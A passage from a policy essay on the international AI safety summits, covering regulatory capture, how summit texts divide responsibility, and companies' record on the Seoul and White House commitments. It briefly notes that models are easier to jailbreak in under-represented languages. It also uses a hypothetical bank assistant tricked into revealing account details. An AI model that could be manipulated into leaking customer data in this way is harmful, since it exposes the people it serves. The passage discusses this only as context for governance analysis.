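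Others think the change corrected a narrow idea of safety. The signatories of the 2023 letter thought a summit about hypothetical disasters had ignored people whom AI was already harming. The Bletchley roundtable on society, chaired by the Stanford policy researcher Marietje Schaake, called the known risks an existential threat to democracy and human rights. Mike Bracken, a British digital consultant, praised the Paris summit for presenting AI as a public asset. Singh and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for the New Delhi summit, that it established development as a proper aim in its own right for international cooperation on AI, where earlier summits had dealt with safety first.

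The later summits corrected the range of topics but did much less for the people the letter described. Its signatories wanted protection from present harms, but after Paris the EU dropped its liability proposal and Britain's institute dropped its work on bias. Investment announcements grew, to roughly 200 billion euros in Paris and over 200 billion dollars in New Delhi. Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, complained that most "public interest" AI projects amount to giving the public more AI.

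The clearest real correction is the companies' promise in New Delhi to test models better in under-represented languages. It serves inclusion and also safety, since models are easier to jailbreak in those languages. Participants at Bletchley had already agreed that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms, but in practice governments avoided firm obligations on both.

### The case that companies capture the agenda

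One explanation for the weakness of these obligations is *capture*, the bending of public policy towards the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies know things about their models that governments do not.
2. Whoever supplies the facts shapes which problems officials see.
3. Companies gain when the resulting obligations are cheap.
4. Nobody else at the table has the means to offset their influence.

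If all four are true, summits will tend to favour problems that companies can address at little cost, even if nobody takes a bribe or lies.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, mostly American, from government, universities and civil society. The interviewer asked about the goals of regulation and of industry, then showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two team members coded the transcripts independently.

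| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame regulation as a gift to China, or offer their own safety policies as the model for rules | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding for university research, and computing power that academics cannot afford | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise favourable examples | 9 |
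| Status | Officials defer to the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first among the channels by a small margin, but the interviewees had the table of channels in front of them, so the counts partly reflect the researchers' own categories. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, which avoids one bias but may add another. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also suggested 14 different public goals for regulation, and without agreement on the public interest, it is hard to prove that a policy goes against it.

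The premise about knowledge is the best supported of the four. Just before Bletchley, Sunak said that only the people who made frontier models were testing them. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for help, and that these companies have a stake in the answer. The safety institutes have narrowed the knowledge gap, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who praised the British institute's speed, described testing that starts when the company gives the institute access to a model.

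It is harder to show that supplying information gives companies control over what officials notice. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, said that companies' focus on text and images drew attention away from AI in policing, surveillance and war. Another described workshops where industry presented certain harms to policymakers as the important ones.

A much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry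 overwhelm regulators with information.

This weakens a simple version of the capture argument but does not refute it. A company's advantage lies in information that others cannot read, such as the results of internal tests, and it can report those results without citing anything. The study also covers only a formal, public channel, and it measures what commenters supplied, not what officials believed.

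The claim that companies gain from cheap obligations needs some care, because the best-known theory of capture, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, predicts that established firms will ask for strict rules to keep newcomers out. Most interviewees, however, feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed AI companies using policy against competitors, and one thought that regulation could hardly add a barrier when a training run already costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise finds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for such barriers.

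A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may welcome a rule that copies their existing practice, because it requires little change from them and forces competitors to catch up. The Seoul commitments fit this description fairly well for companies that had already published a safety framework. Three months before Seoul, another interviewee had worried that such company policies were setting the agenda for regulation.

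Critics of Bletchley suspected that executives talked about extinction because a distant danger doesn't require them to change anything today. This may be true of some, but people with no products to sell shared the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just left Google to speak freely about the risks when he signed the same statement. In any case, an executive can sincerely fear advanced AI and still prefer a remedy that the company designs for itself, so the argument does not depend on insincerity.

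Lobbying figures support the premise that nobody offsets the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, when the total number of AI lobbyists there more than doubled. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry.

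*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* counters that AI threatens the interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, who can press a regulator too. These groups are powerful in national politics, but they mostly defend their own livelihoods. A lawyers' association may resist legal-advice software but not care whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Such groups therefore offset AI companies' influence on some questions and leave others to a few campaigners and academics.

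### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and larger attempt to count cases of regulatory capture, and it describes larger sums of money. It reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a new American campaign fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Before the 2024 election, Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI company, gave 250 million dollars to groups that supported Donald Trump. These sums show how much some technology leaders will spend on politics, but they are not evidence that the money changed a summit text.

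Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection compiled by experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances. Reuters articles from around the Bletchley and Seoul summits contained about two mechanisms each, and those from around the Paris summit contained about three. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed closely by complaints about red tape.

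The study is useful as a catalogue of methods, but Birhane and colleagues make clear that 249 does not measure how much capture took place. The choice of articles had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' collection and only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers, they agreed completely on the mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

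### Whether governments did it themselves

The order of events fits poorly with the capture argument. Three chief executives had urged Sunak to hold a summit, and that summit was the one most concerned with extreme risk. Companies then accepted severe-risk thresholds at Seoul. Safety received less attention in Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts had strong reasons, independent of lobbying, to focus on other goals. France wanted investment and a European AI industry. India wanted technology that would serve its population and a greater voice for developing countries.

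American policy changed with the president. At the time of Bletchley, Joe Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. By the Paris summit, Vance was speaking for an administration that saw regulation as a threat. Governments themselves also left out military AI, one of the largest omissions, because states have obvious reasons to keep their weapons off the agenda. The UK government recorded military AI as a risk that was not a main subject at Bletchley, and the Paris statement covered only non-military uses.

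Birhane and colleagues partly answer this, because their list of mechanisms includes governments that adopt the industry's framing. But a minister who wants economic growth may complain of red tape without prompting from a company. If every such speech counts as capture, the theory cannot be used to distinguish influence from agreement. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without being evidence enough to establish capture.

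Governments' dependence on investment is a better answer. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and that ministers should show some humility. His party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest fear of losing American investment as one possible reason. If they are right, companies shaped the agenda without having to ask, because ministers anticipated their reaction and kept quiet, much as Bachrach and Baratz's professor did.

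Industry and government can also be hard to separate. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the case of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. After leaving office, he joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. When a government treats a company as a national champion, their interests overlap, and evidence that they share a position does not show who persuaded whom.

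The capture argument therefore explains why the companies' obligations were so light better than it explains why the summits changed theme. Host governments moved the summits from catastrophic risk to development mostly for reasons of their own. But the companies' promises remained voluntary under every theme, and those made at Seoul followed a model the companies had written. Records of meetings between host governments and companies in the months before each summit, like those the European Commission keeps, would make it clearer who asked for what.

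## How the summit texts divide responsibility

Whatever topics a host chooses, the participants still have to decide who will do what. At Bletchley, they called the safety of frontier AI "a shared responsibility" but didn't define the phrase. It could mean that each party has its own job, or that every party has to answer for the whole result, which is a much heavier burden.

### Senses of responsibility

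Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on an AI company's model, and a thief tricks the assistant into revealing account details. The AI company, the bank and the thief are all *causally* responsible, which means that each helped cause the leak. Causal responsibility implies no moral judgement. The philosopher Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a storm that is causally responsible for a fallen power line.

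*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to make sure that something does or does not happen. The bank has a duty to fix the assistant before another thief does the same, whoever was at fault the first time. *Backward-looking responsibility* means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has happened. The bank is answerable if it has to explain the leak to its customers, blameworthy if it deserves criticism, and liable if the law makes it pay. A bank that took every reasonable precaution might deserve no blame and still be liable.

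Collins is attracted to the view that a party is to blame for a harm only if it had an earlier duty not to cause it. Vague duties therefore make blame hard to assign. If nobody had a clear duty to test the assistant against thieves, everyone involved can say they did what was asked of them. But a party can have a duty to repair a harm that was not its fault.

Whether a group can have a duty also depends on whether it can make decisions as a group. Collins argues that a company can have one because it has a procedure for making decisions, including some that none of its members would have made alone. "Tech companies" in general cannot, because although they can jointly cause an outcome, they have no way of deciding together what they ought to do. A statement that developers have a responsibility must therefore mean that each developer has one.

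Governments at a summit may share a goal and respond to one another, but they have no common procedure for making decisions. The duties in a declaration therefore fall on each government separately.

### Ways of sharing it

Parties *divide* responsibility when each takes its own task. Their responsibilities *overlap* when several have the same task, as when a developer and a government institute both test a model for the same danger. Under *joint* responsibility, each party answers for the whole outcome. Courts in many countries apply a version of this. If two factories poison a river, for example, a farmer downstream can claim full damages from either one, which then has to recover the other's share itself. The farmer does not have to prove how much each factory spilled, and still gets paid if one is bankrupt.

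Cloud computing is the clearest case of divided responsibility. A provider rents out computers in its data centres, and its contracts and published guidance set out which security tasks fall to the provider and which to the customer. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers, while customers protect their own data and applications. A customer who rents a virtual machine must also update its operating system and configure its firewall, but one who only stores files has much less to do.

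Even the tasks that AWS calls shared are divided. For example, AWS patches the infrastructure, while customers patch their own systems.

This division works fairly well because the tasks are concrete and each side controls what it has to protect. Even so, customers often wrongly assume that the provider handles protections that are their own job, according to the National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). Governments and companies could easily make the same mistake with a paragraph of diplomatic prose, since businesses make it even with a detailed list. The cloud model also covers only the two parties to the contract, the provider and the customer, and leaves out anyone else whose data leaks.

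Technology companies have begun to adapt the model to AI. Microsoft tells its customers that security responsibilities generally lie with whoever performs the task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extends the approach across the AI industry to identify who is accountable for what.

In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports a discussion in Singapore about how much a developer owes to people harmed by a product that another company built on its model. Participants from industry, government and academia tried several comparisons. If a developer is like a supplier of raw materials, it is responsible for the general soundness of the model and little else. If it is more like the maker of a car's brakes, an injured customer might be able to trace the fault back to it. If it is like a university, which is not responsible for its graduates' conduct,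 it has almost no responsibility for the harm.

The comparison with brakes seems the best fit for most frontier models, because developers make important design choices and keep many details private. It fits less well for models whose inner workings anyone can inspect and alter.

Contracts can settle some of this in advance. Norhashim notes that some developers promise to cover customers' losses if a model infringes intellectual property. Banks negotiate specific terms because they are directly liable when their AI systems fail. But smaller firms may have to accept the developer's terms or go without the model, and ordinary users may not understand what they have accepted.

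### The Bletchley texts

The noun "responsibility" appears only once in the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government. Companies and others who develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. This wording implies that everyone else has some ordinary responsibility, but the governments did not describe it. They wrote only that "all actors have a role to play", which is weaker than giving them a duty. The governments also assigned the stronger responsibility to companies that had not signed the declaration.

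Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, took the phrase to cover both the companies and the governments of the countries where they are based. This goes beyond the wording, which mentions only those who develop the technology, but the separate statement on safety testing partly supports his reading because it gives those governments a task of their own.

That statement, which companies also joined, divides the work in more detail than any of the four summit declarations. In the UK government's record, the participants first call safety a shared responsibility, "in particular between the actors developing and deploying" frontier systems. They then assign the following duties:

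- Developers devise and run safety tests, and find technical ways to reduce the risks.
- Deployers (organisations that put a model into use, often inside their own products) and users see to safe use.
- Governments are responsible for "the overall framework for AI in their countries", including standards.

This resembles the cloud model in outline, but it has no list of tasks. "Safe use" could apply to a hospital that lets a model read scans or to a teenager asking a chatbot for advice, and the participants did not explain what either should do. According to Norhashim's report, users who feel remote from an AI system's controls also tend to trust it too much and feel less responsible for the result. Giving users an undefined duty is rather unfair unless developers and deployers also have to tell them what safe use involves.

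The testing statement also gives different roles to the country where a company develops a model and the countries where people use it. The home government has a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the model. The other governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, and the participants planned to share test results with them where this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately". A country that cannot test a model itself must therefore protect its people while depending on another government to decide whether to share the results.

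Collins calls this kind of problem an *ability gap*, where we want to give a party a duty it has no power to fulfil. The participants qualified governments' investment in testing with the phrase "depending on their circumstances". The usual principle is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the phrase makes sense for poor countries, but it also gives rich governments an excuse not to invest.

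On the first day, the hosts asked in turn what frontier developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's roundtable summaries record the view that company safety policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government standards and regulation. Policymakers could use tools such as product safety law. The summaries list three priorities for the international community over the following 12 months, beginning with a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do. Scientists were to design tests that would demonstrate safety to policymakers, but the burden of proof stayed with the companies selling AI.

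This last point is more useful than most of the language about responsibility because it covers cases where evidence is missing. Under it, a company that cannot show its model is safe has not done its part. The governments did not include it in their declaration.

The participants also assigned test design to more than one group. The scientists' roundtable assigned it to scientists, and the next day's testing session assigned it to developers, while governments planned to advance the science of evaluation themselves. This overlap could be useful, since one group's test may catch a danger that another's misses, but the participants did not settle whose test would count if the results disagreed.

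None of the roundtables was about what deployers, users or civil society should do. The published descriptions of the developers' and policymakers' sessions both listed "accountability mechanisms" as a topic, but neither session's summary records a conclusion about them.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At Seoul, the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, according to the Australian government's copy of the texts. They dropped the word "strong" from the Bletchley wording and added deployers. A day later, the ministers reaffirmed the "particular responsibility" of developers but did not mention deployers. "Particular" may mean only that the responsibility is specific to these companies, which is weaker than the Bletchley wording. This one word is limited evidence of a weaker position, however, because the leaders linked the phrase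 to the companies' new safety commitments, which were more concrete than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

Governments also loosened the wording of their own duties. At Bletchley, they recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". At Seoul, the ministers recognised an increasing role in "promoting credible external evaluations", which does not require that the evaluations take place, and only for models that could pose severe risks.

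The Seoul ministers added one task with a date. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this sound like a firmer promise than it was, announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together" on those risks.

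The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, does not contain the word "responsibility" or mention the thresholds. The signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits without adding to them. It is also unclear whom they mean by "we", because the statement opens by mentioning participants from governments, companies, civil society and research but lists only states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. In one of their firmer promises, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Global Dialogue, which states held in 2026.

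The word "responsibility" is also missing from the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Its endorsers "take note of" initiatives six times, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without promising anything. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside suitable government policies. In just over two years, governments had gone from giving developers a special responsibility to welcoming voluntary measures led by industry. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

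The table lists the main safety duties in these texts, along with a few general promises from the later summits.

| Actor | Duty | Verb or phrase used | Deadline | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Ensure the safety of their systems | "have a particularly strong responsibility" | None | Bletchley Declaration | UK government |
| Frontier developers | Devise and run safety tests | "have responsibility to" | None | Bletchley testing statement | UK government |
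| Frontier developers | Improve their safety policies | "must" | "Months, not years" | Bletchley roundtable summaries | UK government |
| Companies at the testing session | Support independent testing of their models | "would support" | The next version of each model | Bletchley chair's summary | UK government |
| Deployers and users | Ensure safe use | "have responsibility for" | None | Bletchley testing statement | UK government |
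| Home governments | See that outsiders evaluate models | "recognise their increasing role"; tests "should" happen | Before and after release | Bletchley testing statement | UK government |
| Governments | Share test results with countries where people will use the model | "will plan to" | None | Bletchley testing statement | UK government |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Build its process for evaluating models | "will be to" | In time for the next generation of models | Bletchley testing statement | UK government |
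| Scientists | Design tests that demonstrate safety | "role is to" | None | Bletchley roundtable summaries | UK government |
| Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Identify thresholds for severe risk | "plan to" | Proposals before the Paris summit | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Australian government |
| "All relevant actors" | Assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy harm | "encourage" | None | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Australian government |
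| Paris participants | Address AI's risks to the integrity of information | "will keep addressing" | None | Paris statement | Prime Minister of Canada |
| New Delhi participants | Turn shared aspirations into concrete actions | "look forward to continued cooperation" | None | New Delhi Declaration | India's Ministry of External Affairs |

The verbs make many of these duties hard to break. A government that "will plan to" share its results only has to make a plan. The strongest verb in the table, "must", comes from the British hosts' non-binding summary of a discussion. Even the requirement to test models before and after release does not specify who should run the outside tests.

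### When a duty fails

Almost all these duties concern future actions, and the few passages about accountability for past actions are weak. At Bletchley, governments encouraged companies and others to provide "transparency and accountability on their plans" for measuring and reducing risks. A company could fully describe its plans without explaining its results. The roundtable on society went a little further and called for clarity on how existing liability rules apply to AI.

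According to the UK government's programme for the leaders' session at Seoul, "a limited number of participants" would report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This provided some accountability, but most participants did not have to report, and the programme specified no consequence for a poor answer.

The summit drafters had reasons to concentrate on the future. They were mainly trying to prevent disasters, and an argument about blame might have driven away the companies whose cooperation they needed. They could also assume that national courts would deal with liability, though that assumption looks weaker now that the EU has dropped its liability proposal. Still, a summit text can name the party that should answer for a failure without setting up a court.

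### What a remedy clause would add

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do this for a wide range of corporate harms. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drew up the 31 principles after several years of consultation with governments, companies and civil society, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They have three parts:

- *States have a duty to protect* people from human rights abuses by companies, through laws, regulation and courts.
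- *Companies have a responsibility to respect* human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in.
- *Victims should have access to remedy*, such as an apology, compensation or an order to stop the harmful conduct.

The different words for states and companies are deliberate. Human rights treaties bind states directly but generally do not bind companies, whose responsibility rests on what society expects of them. A company has this responsibility even where the state neglects its duty, so neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

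The first two parts of the Guiding Principles have rough counterparts in the Bletchley texts, where governments look after the overall framework and developers have a "particularly strong responsibility". The third part, access to remedy, has no counterpart there. The Seoul ministers came closest when they encouraged all relevant actors to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". Their wording is much like that of the Principles, but they didn't specify who owes the remedy. Under the Principles, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, and the state must take appropriate steps to see that victims can obtain it.

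The Guiding Principles also distinguish these companies from one that is linked to a harm only through its products or business partners. The linked company should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it does not have to provide the remedy itself. In the bank example, the bank would probably owe its customers a remedy because it deployed the assistant. The AI company would owe one too if a weakness it had failed to fix contributed to the leak. The company would no doubt argue that it was only linked to the harm, and many AI cases would turn mainly on this dispute.

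A short remedy clause in a summit text could commit developers to help repair serious harm that their models cause or contribute to, and governments to make sure that the people harmed, including those in other countries, can bring a claim. The clause would matter most to countries that import AI, whose citizens may have to seek redress from a company on another continent.

Such a clause would not be legally binding, but neither are the Guiding Principles, and they have still influenced legislation. In 2017, France passed a law that requires its largest companies to plan against human rights abuses in their supply chains and lets victims sue if failing to do so causes harm. The law came six years after the Principles, which is a long time in AI. Access to remedy also remains the least developed part of the Principles in practice. A clause would therefore be a modest gain by itself, though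 it would give campaigners and parliaments an agreed standard to quote.

Proving who caused a harm would be difficult. Collins discusses a similar problem with plastic waste in the Pacific Ocean, where Coca-Cola could argue that if its bottles had not ended up there, Pepsi's would have. An AI company could likewise say that an attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model. Collins replies that the users of plastic, taken together, did make the difference. This explains the harm but does not help a victim much, because such a loose group cannot pay compensation. Joint liability would let the victim claim the full amount from any company that contributed, but that company might then have to pay for mistakes that were mostly another's.

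Compensation is also a poor answer to the catastrophic risks that led to the Bletchley summit. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and money cannot compensate people who have died. For these risks, it would be more useful to specify who must step in when someone else fails. Collins raises this question about what she calls *fulfilment gaps*, where a party is able to do its duty but does not, and others may have to do it instead. A summit text could provide, for instance, that if a developer releases a dangerous model without adequate tests, its home government will test the model itself or order the company to withdraw it. The government would have to act quickly, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies.

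## What companies promised and what they did

A government can step in when a company breaks a promise only if someone can tell that the company has broken it. A promise is easy to check when it has a named maker, specific content, a deadline, a test of whether it was kept and a penalty for breaking it. A builder's promise to repair a roof by 1 June, and to refund the owner if a surveyor then finds a leak, has all five. If the builder promises only to improve the roof "as appropriate", the owner can never show that he broke his word. The companies' promises at the AI summits fall between these two examples.

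### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 name the companies that made them, which are the original sixteen and four that joined later (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax). Every company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, the one firm deadline in the commitments. It is easy to check whether a company has published one.

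The eight numbered clauses, which AGORA reproduces in full, cover the framework's content and the company's conduct afterwards. None has its own deadline.

| Clause | What each company promised | What outsiders can check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether it publishes an assessment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations |
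| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close each model comes | Whether it publishes thresholds, with reasons and examples | Where the thresholds lie, and whether to consult its government |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Whether it publishes an explanation | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | Whether it publishes a procedure | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
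| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Very little | How much to spend |
| VI | Follow clauses I to V and assign staff and resources | Whether it names the people responsible | How much is enough |
| VII | Report publicly on how it carries out clauses I to VI | Whether it publishes reports | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to include |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Whether it publishes an explanation | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

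The strongest promise, in Clause IV, is to hold back any model whose risk the company cannot bring below its own threshold. To prove that a company broke this promise, an outsider would need to know the company's threshold and how much risk remained after safeguards, and both facts come from the company. A release is public, but a company can train a model or use it internally without outsiders noticing. The drafters added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who would assess this.

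The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. It applies once to assessments before and during training, and three times to dealings with outsiders: considering their evaluations, consulting governments on thresholds, and giving governments details that the public does not see. Some flexibility is reasonable, because an assessment halfway through a short training run might not be informative. But the company judges what is appropriate, so it can decline all of these steps without breaking its promise.

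Clause VII similarly lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company should withhold instructions for defeating its safeguards. Commercial secrets are a harder case because the company has to weigh its own loss against the public's gain, and the public cannot check its judgment without seeing the information.

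The Seoul text's most important qualification, which comes before the numbered clauses, is that the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. This applies to clause IV too, so a company could arguably drop its pledge to hold back a dangerous model and still comply, as long as it publicly explained why.

The commitments include no penalties, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation, and no body is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken them.

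### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 cover publishing usage data and testing models in more languages. Kumar (2026) explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies can publish their usage statistics directly or through international collaborations, and that the work on languages includes new tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Kumar mentions no deadline for either promise and no standard that models must meet.

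The promise on usage data is easier to check than clause IV of the Seoul text, since anyone can see whether a company has published figures. But a company can choose which uses to count, and a few flattering statistics might be enough to keep the promise. The larger difference is that neither of the two New Delhi promises, as Kumar describes them, would require a company to withhold a product. Companies promised information and better tests there, whereas at Seoul they had promised restraint, at least on paper.

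Better tests in more languages would still be valuable. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise a "massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Companies often test models with translated English questions, which may miss what local people need to know. Tuberculosis is common in India, for example, but a health test written for Western users may hardly mention it. A model could pass a translation of that test and still give poor answers to an Indian patient with a persistent cough.

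The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, and the companies seem to have kept control of it. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the initiative preserves flexibility in tools and methods. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators independent of the companies and regular publication of the results. They work for advocacy and research groups that want a part in this testing, but their point about translated questions is still sound. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

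### Who published a safety framework

By March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to METR's list. One of the twelve, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR listed nothing from the remaining six.

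The same six companies were still missing from the list in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Two of them, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, had still not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies.

| Signatories | March 2025 | Latest record | Source |
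|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | Published | Published | METR; Stelling and colleagues |
| xAI | Draft | Final version published in August 2025 | METR; Stelling and colleagues |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Not among the twelve frameworks scored in 2025 | METR; Stelling and colleagues |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI | Not among the twelve frameworks scored in 2025 | METR; Stelling and colleagues |
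| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | None by June 2026 | METR; Future of Life Institute |
| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None in the 2025 study | METR; Stelling and colleagues |

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published a framework and partly put it into use, but the institute's 2026 index advises the company to publish one. The later entry is more likely to be right, because it agrees with Stelling and colleagues. Z.ai's chief executive is the only head of the nine companies in the index to have signed an October 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a much stricter rule than any Z.ai has published for itself.

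The other two Chinese signatories, 01.AI and Minimax, are also among the six. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed. Chinese companies have made similar promises at home, according to a Carnegie article that METR lists among its resources, so those without a Seoul framework may still have a safety policy.

Mistral's failure is harder to excuse, since the deadline was a summit hosted by its home country. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework, but that does not fulfil its Seoul promise to publish one. Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for the company. A year later, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech at the New Delhi summit.

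### Disclosure and the White House promises

Seven of the companies had already made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The Seoul signatories also agreed to follow a list of "best practices" that covers the same eight subjects in the same order, so the companies' record on the White House commitments is relevant to Seoul too.

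In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

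The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had been a signatory for only five months. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI safety institute access to their models.

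Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its model weights carefully but says nothing about it scores zero, while one that describes its security in a blog post can score well. Secrecy about security is partly justified, because a detailed description would help attackers. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible.

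Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. The promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half the companies received full credit without making any models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required.

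The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models can do, but it would want to advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. These reports would cost little to produce, and the Swiss hosts could easily ask for them in Geneva.

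### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, examined the written policies instead. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A framework scored zero on any criterion it ignored, and firm, detailed commitments scored more than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

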